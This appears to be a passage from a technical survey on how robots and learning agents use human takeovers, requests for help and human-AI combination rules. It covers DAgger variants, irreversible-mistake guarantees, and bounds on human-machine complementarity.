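Most of the time, a human supervisor doesn't take over, and how strongly this suggests that the robot's move was good depends on whether she was watching. Suppose 20% of the robot's moves are bad and that, when she is watching, she takes over after 90% of bad moves and 5% of good ones. If she always watches, the probability that a move was bad falls from 20% to 2.6% when she doesn't take over. If she watches 60% of the time, it falls only to 10.6%. A takeover raises the probability to 82% in both cases, because she can't take over without watching. A learner that doesn't know how often she watches should therefore trust her takeovers more than her inaction.

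Many methods assume that people respond to the robot's latest action. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this on about 200,000 recorded steps in which eight people supervised simulated robot arms on three tasks. They trained a reference policy to estimate how good each situation and action was, and found that the robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not a takeover followed. Takeovers came after a longer period in which the robot had stopped making progress or had regressed. When a person doesn't take over, the reason may therefore be only that the robot hasn't been stuck for long enough.

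A model based on recent progress identified 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the latest action. But only about one in six of the takeovers predicted by the recent-progress model actually happened, so even the better model doesn't explain most of the timing of people's takeovers.

The corrections were often poor. After a typical corrective action, the reference policy would have needed 3.16 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the human stepped in. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Participants steered with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views, so the controls may explain some of the poor corrections. They also took over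 from positions the robot had got into, which they might never have reached themselves.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) compares two ways of training a detector to decide when a robot needs correcting. A version trained on moments when a human was already correcting the robot never triggered in ten runs without a human. A version trained on the moments just before a takeover triggered in all ten. During a correction, the human's steering puts the robot in situations it may never reach on its own. On held-out data from a task of inserting a marker pen, however, the second version identified only 17 of 36 takeovers.

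The timing may also reveal what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) treats when a person makes a correction as evidence about her goal, separate from the correction itself. For example, if she stops a robot arm carrying a cup as soon as it turns towards the sink, she probably didn't want the cup in the sink. If she waits until the arm is lowering the cup, she may object only to the spot where the arm is about to put it.

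### From expert labels to requests for help

The simplest way to teach a robot is to have it imitate recorded demonstrations. But one mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step of a 100-step task while it is still on course. It takes one wrong step on average if it always recovers immediately, but about 37 if it never recovers from the first.

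In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The robot acts, an expert records what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the robot retrains with these examples added to its data. As Teegavarapu and colleagues explain, this makes the total error grow in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square. But people find it hard to say what they would do in an unfamiliar situation when they aren't operating the controls.

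In HG-DAgger, a variant from 2019, the expert watches the robot and takes over when she sees fit. This makes her corrections more natural, but she has to watch constantly, which is impractical with a fleet of robots. In other variants, the robot decides when to hand over control. SafeDAgger does so when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the expert's. EnsembleDAgger also does so when several copies of the policy disagree, a sign that the situation is new. LazyDAgger adds a stricter condition for returning control to the robot, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

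Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, combine two reasons to ask. The robot requests help if a situation is novel, or if it is risky, meaning that the robot is unlikely to finish the task from there by itself. The designer sets a budget, such as requests on 1% of steps, and the method derives its thresholds from that. The burden on the human is

(number of switches) × (time lost per switch + actions per takeover).

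When learning to thread a ring over a peg in simulation, ThriftyDAgger switched to the human 0.9 times per attempt and used 44 of her actions, while SafeDAgger switched 3.9 times and used 20. Counting both her actions and the time steps lost to switching, ThriftyDAgger burdens her less if each switch wastes more than about eight time steps.

| Training method | Successes in 100 attempts without help |
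|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations only | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 |

Removing either the novelty test or the risk test reduced ThriftyDAgger's score to 49. Hoque and colleagues also ran a small study in which ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for LazyDAgger, and the players found 33 pairs of cards instead of 21. When people watched the robots instead of playing the game, the robots also completed 5.1 tasks.

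The risk test is based on the chance of failure by the end of the task, so it can avoid the mistake in the driving example. The car's chance of failing alone is already 30% at the first step, so any threshold below that would trigger an early handover. But like Chow's threshold, the test ignores how well the human would do, whereas the rule from Joshi and colleagues compares the human with the policy.

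### Learning from imperfect takeovers

HG-DAgger trains the robot to copy what the human does after taking over, including any detours. It can also go wrong when people use different but equally good methods. If one person grasps an object from the left and another from the right, a robot that averages their movements may reach between the two. Another method, RLIF, penalises what the robot did just before a takeover. This is reasonable if people react at once, but if they wait until progress has stalled, the penalty may fall on a harmless step long after the real mistake.

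Teegavarapu and colleagues designed Q-OIL to use takeovers as suggestions about what to try. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and estimating how much reward each will lead to. Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the actions the human took, so the robot explores similar ones. The robot keeps using them only if they also help it complete the task. The bonuses become rarer as the human takes over less often.

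The robot could learn to get stuck because of the bonus. Reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an action that gets the robot stuck would receive credit for the bonus when the human takes over. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates. One covers only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes all later rewards from the first, so the actions that made the takeover necessary get no credit for the bonus. Without this separation, performance in simulations got worse as the bonus grew.

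Four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL succeeded more often than the earlier methods. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher and it needed almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a large pretrained robot model on two tasks that need two arms. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with copying what people did when they took over.

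| Task | Measure | Comparison method | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | Full success | 0% | 50% |
| | Share of training steps under human control | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Full success | 30% | 70% |
| | Share of training steps under human control | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The coffee result is based on ten attempts per method, and only one person supervised the training on the single-arm robot. The advantage also depends on the takeovers being imperfect. In simulation, when a program that always succeeded supplied the corrections, most of the methods learned quickly, and copying the takeovers was competitive.

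The switch to human control can also add errors to the data, which a learner would copy if it imitated the whole takeover. *ROVE* (2026), which treats takeovers of humanoid robots as a mixture of good and bad examples, cites evidence that a robot hand can jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards if the operator's hand isn't in the same position when she takes control.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a way to make takeovers earlier and more informative. Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements at once, so the robot may have carried out part of a bad plan before the operator notices. In this system, a headset or similar display shows her the planned motion in the real workspace, and she can take over before it starts. The system then pairs the unexecuted plan with what she did from the same position over the same length of time. The learner can compare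 the two directly, so it does not have to infer which earlier step made her intervene.

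## Guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

The robots in these experiments could miss the peg and try again. A coding agent that deletes the only copy of last month's measurements can't try again, so it can't learn to avoid that mistake by making it. Some theorists have studied what they can guarantee about a learner in such cases if it can ask a human for help.

### Two doors

Suppose a learner must choose between two identical doors that lock behind it. Behind one it receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and behind the other it receives nothing. Picking at random gives it a 50% chance of ruin, and always picking the left door fails if the reward is behind the right one. Over T steps, every strategy has an expected shortfall, or regret, of about T/2 or more in at least one of the two arrangements, so no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. *Safe Learning Under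 Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Most reinforcement learning theory does not address mistakes that cannot be undone. Some of it resets the environment after each attempt or assumes, as the usual bounds do, that the learner can always return to where it was. Other work evaluates the learner only on the states it actually reaches. By that standard, a learner whose mistake has left it in a state where every action is equally worthless gets a perfect score from then on, because no other action would do better.

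Algorithms built on such assumptions are dangerous where the assumptions are false. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that they eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore by trying things. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general result. A learner that is certain to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything, so in the end it either destroys itself or loses the ability to. (The proof excludes environments that promise near-maximal reward for ever, where a learner could safely stop exploring.)

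Prior knowledge can help a learner avoid mistakes that can't be undone. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) gives methods that handle irreversible decisions, such as driving down a slope too steep to climb again, without a mentor. But the methods need to know in advance which states each action can lead to. From this a learner can work out which actions are irreversible, but not how good their outcomes will be. Kosoy observes that for any task a person can do, somebody already has the missing knowledge. That knowledge is often partly intuitive and hard to write down, but a learner can get at it by asking.

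### Why occasional questions are not enough

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) shows that access to help does not solve the problem by itself. In the paper's model, the learner can ask a human *mentor*, who shows what she would do in the current situation. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes the probabilities.

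If the number of questions a policy asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe provably shrinks to zero, even if the mentor herself would never cause one.

In the proof, each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections, at least 90% of the sections never receive a question, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong half the time. With the steepest risk that the proof allows, each wrong guess has about a 1 in 400,000 chance of causing catastrophe. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the chance of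 having avoided catastrophe is about 32%. With a billion steps and a million questions, it is about 2%.

The mentor in this example is hard to learn from because her rule changes direction at random thousands of times, and the proof can include more changes as the number of steps grows. Real mentors are presumably more regular, and the positive results depend on an explicit assumption about how regular they are.

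### Local generalization

One requirement is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family with a finite VC dimension, the measure of richness introduced earlier for classifiers. For example, the policies of the form "descend any slope below a certain angle", one for each angle, make up a family with a VC dimension of 1.

The other is *local generalization*. If the mentor's action was safe in one state, it has to be nearly as safe in a similar one. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in state s, and m(s) for the mentor's action in s. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is that

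|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′),

where L limits how fast the risk can rise with distance.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell illustrate this with spots on an X-ray. If a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot, she can probably ignore a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location. If the danger jumps at 3 mm, the two spots aren't really similar, and a good description of the X-ray would put them far apart. The learner only has to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state in its memory. It does not need the value of L or the full description.

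Neither requirement is enough alone. The line with 100,000 sections satisfies local generalization, but that is not enough there. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that a learnable mentor does not help if similar states can have unrelated risks.

### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues works as follows when there are two actions.

1. Before starting, list enough candidate rules to approximate every policy the mentor might have. Give them equal weight, and start with an empty memory.
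2. Observe the current state.
3. Propose an action, choosing each one with a probability equal to the total weight of the rules that favour it.
4. Search the memory for the nearest state in which the mentor chose this same action.
5. If that state is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, ask the mentor. Do what she would do, and store the state with her answer.
6. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
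7. At every step, familiar or not, also ask with a small fixed probability. Whenever this happens, divide the weight of each rule that disagrees with her answer by about 2.7, and rescale the weights.

For example, a rover might have ε set to half a degree and a mentor who has driven down a 10° slope and gone round a 25° one. At a slope of 10.3°, the rover proposes to descend, finds a matching answer 0.3° away and goes ahead. At 18°, it has no answer within half a degree, so it asks the mentor. If it proposes to descend a slope of 24.8°, it also asks, because the only stored answer within half a degree, at 25°, was to go round.

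In the published algorithm, the learner takes its own action in a familiar state even if a random check in line 7 has just shown that the mentor would act differently. The proof holds without fixing this, but an engineer implementing the algorithm would surely fix it.

The random checks keep the number of mistakes low, and because of the memory, a mistake in a familiar state adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe. For the rover, with slopes rescaled to run from 0 to 1, L equal to 1 and constants ignored, the learner can make about 330 mistakes in a million steps. With ε at 0.001, they add at most about 0.33 to the chance of catastrophe. Over a trillion steps the learner can make about 21,000 mistakes, but ε falls to a millionth, so the most they can add is about 0.02.

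The total added chance of catastrophe has to shrink towards zero because one catastrophe can forfeit all later reward. The proof splits the learner's shortfall into the harm from ending up in worse states than the mentor would and the harm from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. The total bounds the harm from worse actions, and T times the total bounds the harm from worse states. If the total shrinks towards zero, the shortfall therefore grows more slowly than T.

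The benchmark is the reward the mentor would have received by acting alone from the same starting point, along her own path. If she would open the good door and the learner opens the bad one, the learner's regret includes the reward lost at every later step. Following her through the bad door adds no regret. The theorem also covers a mediocre mentor, but then it guarantees only roughly mediocre results.

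### How many questions it takes

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the number of questions and the regret grow roughly in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table ignores constants.

| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Questions in a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 5.6 million (0.6%) |
| 2 | 100,000 (10%) | 32 million (3%) |
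| 10 | 530,000 (53%) | 390 million (39%) |
| 100 | 930,000 (93%) | 900 million (90%) |

In ten dimensions, the share of steps with a question would not fall to 10% until the learner had taken 10^22 steps.

The exponent comes from a trade-off. A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful, but the learner then needs answers at more closely spaced points, about 1/ε^n of them in n dimensions. More random checks mean fewer mistakes but more questions. Over a million steps in one dimension, the learner needs about 1,000 answers to cover the line and 32,000 random checks. In ten dimensions, it needs about 285,000 answers for coverage and 530,000 random checks.

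The ignored constants can be large, and one is the greatest distance between states, raised to the power n. If a state consists of ten measurements (n = 10), each between 0 and 1, that distance can reach √10, which makes the constant 100,000. Over a million steps, the bound then allows a question at every step, so it does not limit the number of questions. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect an archive of the mentor's past decisions to help a great deal, since the learner would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

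The algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly. In practice that means recognising unfamiliar situations without error, which nobody knows how to do.

### What the black box must still satisfy

The learner never models the mentor's reasons, so in that sense she is a black box. But the theorem applies only if

- she always gives the same answer in the same state;
- her answer depends only on what the learner can observe;
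- her policy belongs to the known, learnable family;
- she is available at every step and answers before the learner acts.

The environment must also be random enough that no small region of states is too likely to come next. Otherwise, the mentor's policy family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement that even the rover's rule about slopes does not meet.

An operator who tires during the afternoon violates the consistency requirement. The engineer could add the operator's tiredness to the state, but would have to measure it, and the state would gain another dimension. Private information violates the requirement about observable facts, because no candidate rule can predict different answers to two deletions that look identical to the learner.

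The proof needs consistent answers because it assumes that one candidate rule predicts the mentor perfectly. If she slips at random 5% of the time, even the best rule disagrees with her about 50,000 times in a million steps. The standard approach in learning theory is to count only how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule. For a learner that sees every answer, that excess grows like √T over T steps.

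This is too weak for the last step of the argument. The excess multiplied by ε has to shrink to zero, so ε must fall faster than 1/√T. In two dimensions, covering the space at that spacing takes more than T answers, so the learner would have to ask at every step. In one dimension, fewer than T answers can be enough. If one rule makes no errors, the number of mistakes can be far below √T, so ε can be larger.

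A mistake by the mentor also has a lasting harmful effect on the algorithm. If the rover's mentor accidentally says "descend" at 25° once, the algorithm stores that answer, and any later proposal to descend a slope within half a degree of 25° passes the test.

### A mentor whose choices vary

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a different method, which allows the mentor to act randomly. The learner tries to act with the same probabilities as the mentor, in an environment that never resets. It weights possible models of her by the evidence and considers those with the most weight. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the mentor what to do.

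For example, one model might predict that the mentor says "yes" with probability 2/3, and another might predict 1/3. The learner then says "yes" with probability 1/3, says "no" with probability 1/3, and asks with probability 1/3. Once the mentor's answers have ruled out the second model, the learner says "yes" with probability 2/3 and stops asking. It asks only when the models disagree, so a mentor who is merely unpredictable does not cause endless requests.

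Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is sufficiently unlikely with the mentor in charge, it stays unlikely with the learner in charge. They also prove that the probability that the learner asks the mentor falls towards zero. The usual results on imitation, including those behind methods that learn from takeovers, assume that the task restarts, so this result is more useful when mistakes cannot be undone. In a toy simulation, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly don't fit their tastes. The learner began with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs.

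The true model must be on the list with some initial weight, and updating such a list is impractical for a realistic mentor. Private information also remains a problem. If an operator blocks half of all deletions because she knows which folders matter, the learner will imitate her by allowing a random half, and so destroy folders she would have saved. The proof rules this out by assuming that nothing hidden affects both her choice and the outcome.

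### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy's *delegative* learner uses a person's actions as evidence of what is safe and works out for itself what is best. It can therefore outperform that person, which can't be expected of a learner that imitates.

Kosoy assumes that the adviser is "sane". She never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state she takes the best action with at least some small probability. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser. It then works in intervals:

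- At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
- Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses. If any of them implies that the adviser would never do this here, the action might be a trap, and the learner hands her the decision.
- It updates its beliefs after every step and drops hypotheses that have become too improbable. Without this it could never take a small risk.

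In the two-door problem, one question is enough. The adviser never opens the bad door, so whichever one she opens is the good one.

Suppose a robot chooses among three routes every day. One would destroy it, and the other two are safe, with values of 0.2 and 1. The adviser takes the route worth 0.2 on nine days in ten and the route worth 1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.28. By watching her, the robot learns that both routes are safe. It can then take the better one every day and earn 1, while the imitator would still average 0.28.

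Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, which is a much higher standard than the adviser's performance. If the learner plans over a horizon of about H steps, its average shortfall per step shrinks like 1/H^(1/4), and the number of questions it asks grows only like H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32 questions for a horizon of a million steps. The learner is bound to get some information from each question about which hypothesis is true, so it can't ask many. But the constants grow quickly as hypotheses are added and as the adviser picks the best action less often. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an adviser who picks the best one 1% of the time, the number of questions rises from 32 to about 60,000.

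The sanity condition is also strict, since it requires that the adviser never enter a trap. If she enters one even once by accident, her action contradicts the true hypothesis, and the learner discards that hypothesis.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe a learner that is cautious about which model of its environment is true. It considers the most probable models that together account for a share β of its belief, such as 95%. It scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of these models, then picks the plan with the highest score.

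To decide whether to ask the mentor, the learner draws one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the value of following her. It asks her when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is zero.

For each of the two doors, one of this learner's models matches the true environment except that opening the door means no reward ever again. No observation can count against that model until somebody opens the door. As long as β is high enough for the learner to consider both models, each door has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner leaves the choice to the mentor.

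The same reasoning covers any event that has never happened, including events that the designers could not describe. If w is the initial weight of the model in which the event ends all reward, then the learner never causes it for the first time with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/w.

If w is one in a million, a guarantee of 99% requires a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter prove that even a learner this cautious does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. The learner can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 1/2, the learner ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

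The theorem does not give a rate, so the learner might become self-sufficient after a thousand steps or a trillion. Cohen and Hutter explain that traps make a bound on regret impossible in environments as general as theirs. The calculation is also intractable for all but very simple sets of models.

### Comparing the assumptions

| Method | What the human must be like | What the learner starts with | Benchmark | Questions asked |
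|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Consistent and learnable, possibly mediocre | A family of policies and a perfect measure of distance | The mentor's reward | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Cohen, Hutter and Nanda | Possibly random | A list of models that includes the true mentor | Events unfold much as under the mentor | Probability falls to zero |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, sometimes acts optimally | A finite list that includes the true environment and adviser | The best possible policy | About H^(1/4) |
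| Cohen and Hutter | Possibly random, possibly mediocre | Lists that include the true environment and mentor | At least the mentor's reward, eventually | Probability falls to zero, at no stated rate |

Kosoy's method has the highest benchmark and the slowest growth in questions, but it requires the most of the human. An engineer can use it only if they can rule out the operator ever approving a disastrous command. The pessimistic learner tolerates such a mistake, but its protection against a particular event ends once the mentor has caused that event. Plaut and colleagues don't use lists of possible worlds, and of the work compared here, only theirs gives a rate for an unlimited number of states. That rate is useful only if a few numbers describe each state.

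In all four methods the human chooses the action, whereas with a permission prompt she judges an action the learner proposes. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if it is too complicated for her to ever stumble into herself. An operator facing a full disk might clear a cache she knows is safe to delete and never think of touching `old_runs`, but still click "allow" on a one-line request to delete that folder. These theorems would cover the coding agent only if it asked the operator what she would do.

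## What can be promised about the combined human and machine

When mistakes can be corrected, a learner can find out by trial and error which decisions the human makes better. Much content moderation allows this, since a moderator can restore a post that the system wrongly removed.

*A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) treats such repeated decisions as a game between two players with the same goal. In each round, the machine receives some information and sends the human a recommendation. She combines it with her own information and chooses one of K actions. Both players then see her action and its reward, which lies between 0 and 1, but not the reward another action would have given. The machine chooses from N₁ policies and the human from N₂. The benchmark for regret is the pair of policies that works best together.

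### A fixed human as one more option

In learning to defer, the machine either picks one of the K actions itself or hands the case to a human who follows the same policy throughout. Bordt and von Luxburg show that the expected regret after T rounds can then be kept to at most

√(8T(K + 1) ln N₁).

The 1 stands for the extra option of deferring. With two actions and 1,000 policies, the bound is about 12,900 after a million rounds, or 0.013 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is about 1,290, or 0.13 per round. That is too loose to be much use if the human is only a few percentage points better than the machine.

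The number of policies has little effect on the bound because it is inside a logarithm. Going from 1,000 policies to a million raises the bound by only 41%. The bound can grow this slowly because each round tests many policies at once. If the machine defers a post, the result is evidence about every policy on its list that would have deferred it.

The machine doesn't need a model of how the human decides or what private information she has. If its list of policies includes one that always defers and the best one that never does, its average reward will eventually be at least about as high as that of the better party alone. For complementarity, the list must also contain a policy that divides the cases well between human and machine.

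### When the human must learn to read the machine

Many systems instead show the human a risk score or a highlighted image, and she has to work out what to make of it. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that regret can then be at least

c√(T × N₁)

in the worst case, where c is a fixed constant. Regret still grows with the square root of T, but N₁ is no longer inside a logarithm. Going from 1,000 policies to a million now multiplies the bound by about 32, because the machine may have to try its policies one at a time.

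Either private information or opacity is enough to cause this. By opacity, the paper means that neither player knows how the other would have acted in a different situation. Suppose the machine highlights part of a scan and the doctor decides to treat. The machine can't tell whether she would have made the same decision with a different highlight, so the result is evidence about only one policy. The lower bound holds even if the doctor never changes how she responds, provided there is no limit on what the machine can show her. Learning to defer avoids the bound because the human's way of responding is fixed and the machine has only a short menu of recommendations.

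If the human and the machine are both learning, they also have to coordinate. Suppose the machine marks each post red or green and the moderator removes all posts of one colour. If red means harmful, she is right 90% of the time when she removes the red posts and 10% of the time when she removes the green ones. Swapping the machine's colours swaps these figures, so it is impossible to tell which policy is better for either one without knowing the other's policy.

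Bordt and von Luxburg define *policy-space independence* as the absence of this problem. It holds if the difference in average reward between any two machine policies is the same whatever policy the human follows. In the example, the difference is 80 points in one direction or the other, depending on the moderator. Under independence both players can learn separately, and their regret is at most

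√(8T × max(K, R) × ln max(N₁, N₂)),

where R is the number of possible recommendations. A fixed human always satisfies the condition. So does a fixed rule for which cases go to whom, as long as nobody adjusts the rule while the players are learning.

Without independence, the human can choose which of the machine's policies to run. This keeps regret below √(2TKN₁ ln(N₁N₂)), which is close to the lower bound. With two actions, 1,000 human policies and a million rounds, the upper bound is about 19,000 for ten machine policies and 235,000 for 1,000. This supports the common practice of preparing a few designs from old data and testing them with users. But the calculation assumes that the human updates probabilities flawlessly, which Bordt and von Luxburg acknowledge nobody can do. They conjecture, but have not proved, that learning is just as hard when the machine can only suggest one of two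 actions and both players are learning.

### When the two confidences agree in direction

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, identify a condition that makes the human's task easier. In their model, she makes every decision and always learns the right answer afterwards. She knows how confident she is that, say, a patient has an infection, and she sees how confident the machine is. If she distinguishes four levels of confidence and the machine reports one of 100 levels, she has 400 combinations to learn about. In the worst case, her regret grows at least in proportion to √(400 × T).

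The two confidences are perfectly *aligned* if the chance of infection never falls when either of them rises. The best policy is then a threshold on the machine's confidence for each level of hers. For example, if she strongly suspects an infection, she might treat whenever the machine's confidence is above 20%, and if she doubts it, only above 80%. She has to learn four thresholds instead of 400 separate answers, and each patient provides evidence about many possible thresholds.

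Under perfect alignment, Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to √(4 × T × log T). If she has few levels compared with the number of rounds, the 4 drops out as well. Ignoring constants, after 10,000 patients the lower bound without alignment is 2,000, and the upper bounds with alignment are about 610 and 300. The benefit is smaller when the machine reports its confidence less finely. With ten levels instead of 100, the lower bound without alignment is only about 630.

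The researchers replayed data from two experiments, a card game with 703 participants and a set of four judgement tasks with 471. Alignment was never perfect, but algorithms that assumed it had lower regret than one that didn't in every card-game group and in three of the four tasks. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where higher machine confidence often didn't mean a higher chance of a high income. The learners in these tests were algorithms, so the results don't show how quickly a person would learn. The model also doesn't cover an operator who never finds out whether the command she blocked was harmful.

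### No free lunch for fixed rules

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for combining the two opinions, even a sensible one such as following whichever party is more confident, is a safe substitute for this learning.

Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability. They call a rule for combining these probabilities into an answer *reliable* if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the cases are like. This is a low standard, yet every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party. The only exceptions are when another party is completely certain, and when the followed party gives exactly 50%, in which case the rule gives a fixed answer.

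Take 100 commands that a machine and an operator each judge for harm.

| Machine's probability of harm | Operator's probability of harm | Commands | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

The machine and the operator are both calibrated. The machine assigns a 0.9 probability of harm to 60 commands, of which 54 are harmful, and 0.4 to ten, of which four are. The operator's counts are the same. Either alone would make 13 mistakes. Following the more confident party means treating all 20 disputed commands as harmful, which is wrong for 12 of them and, with three more mistakes in the last row, makes 15 in total. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.65 for each disputed command and leads to the same 15 mistakes, so both rules do worse than either party alone.

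Peng and colleagues use a similar construction in the general proof. If a rule sometimes disagrees with each party, they build cases in which those disagreements are mistakes, then add other cases that keep every party calibrated.

An engineer with records of past commands can do better by treating disputed commands as safe, since only eight of the 20 were harmful. This rule makes 11 mistakes, fewer than either party makes alone. In a different set of commands, 18 of the 20 disputed ones could be harmful with both parties still calibrated, and the right rule would then be to follow the more confident party. Calibration can't determine which rule is right because it describes each party separately, and the choice depends on what happens when they disagree. The theorem doesn't apply to learning to defer, because that method learns from records of the human's answers alongside the correct ones.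 Alignment can speed up this learning but can't replace it, since the confidences in the table are perfectly aligned and the engineer still needed the records.

Independent errors can also make a group more accurate than its members. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. But an engineer can't generally ensure that a human and a machine err independently.

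The theorem still allows one simple arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only when it is certain. Being 95% confident isn't enough, because the cases where it is 95% confident may be exactly the ones where the other party knows better. The result applies only when the score is the number of correct answers. If the score is squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities is never worse than using the weaker party's.

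### Errors that go together

A common way to combine a person's answer with a model's probabilities is to treat the answer as independent evidence. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a command is harmful, and an operator who is right 80% of the time, whether or not a command is harmful, also judges it harmful. Treating her answer as independent evidence raises the probability to about 97%. But if she read only the description the model was given and added nothing to it, the correct figure is still 90%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this double counting occurs even with the best possible model. In a test with image labels from 145 people, the best-calibrated version of the model never produced the best combination.

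How much does a person need to know about shared errors before using a machine's forecasts? Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who can easily compare her forecasts with the machine's but rarely sees outcomes. With normally distributed errors and a squared-error score, she can be sure of improving on her own forecasts only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is error).

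Here γ is the highest plausible covariance between her errors and the machine's, and δ is the lowest plausible covariance between the machine's forecasts and the truth. If half of her variance is error and δ is 0.4, γ must be below 0.2. The more accurate she is, the less her errors can covary with the machine's. If their errors tend in opposite directions, the condition always holds as long as δ is above zero.

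Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 and its smaller version. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.216 on predicting the results of 43 survey experiments. Prompts that asked for a different line of reasoning made the correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that case, combining the forecasts reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

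### Asking when more than one option remains

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask its user what she meant. If she says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, a language model lists possible actions and scores each one. The robot acts if exactly one option passes a threshold, and otherwise asks her to choose.

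The threshold comes from past examples with known answers. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the correct action these scores:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.10.

For a success rate of 80%, the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.30, because (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, a result that is rounded up if necessary. If a new example comes from the same source, its correct action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has at least an 80% chance of being in the top eight and passing.

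If the model scores the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, both pass the threshold and the robot asks the human. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot picks it up. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being accurate. A worse model gives correct actions lower scores, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

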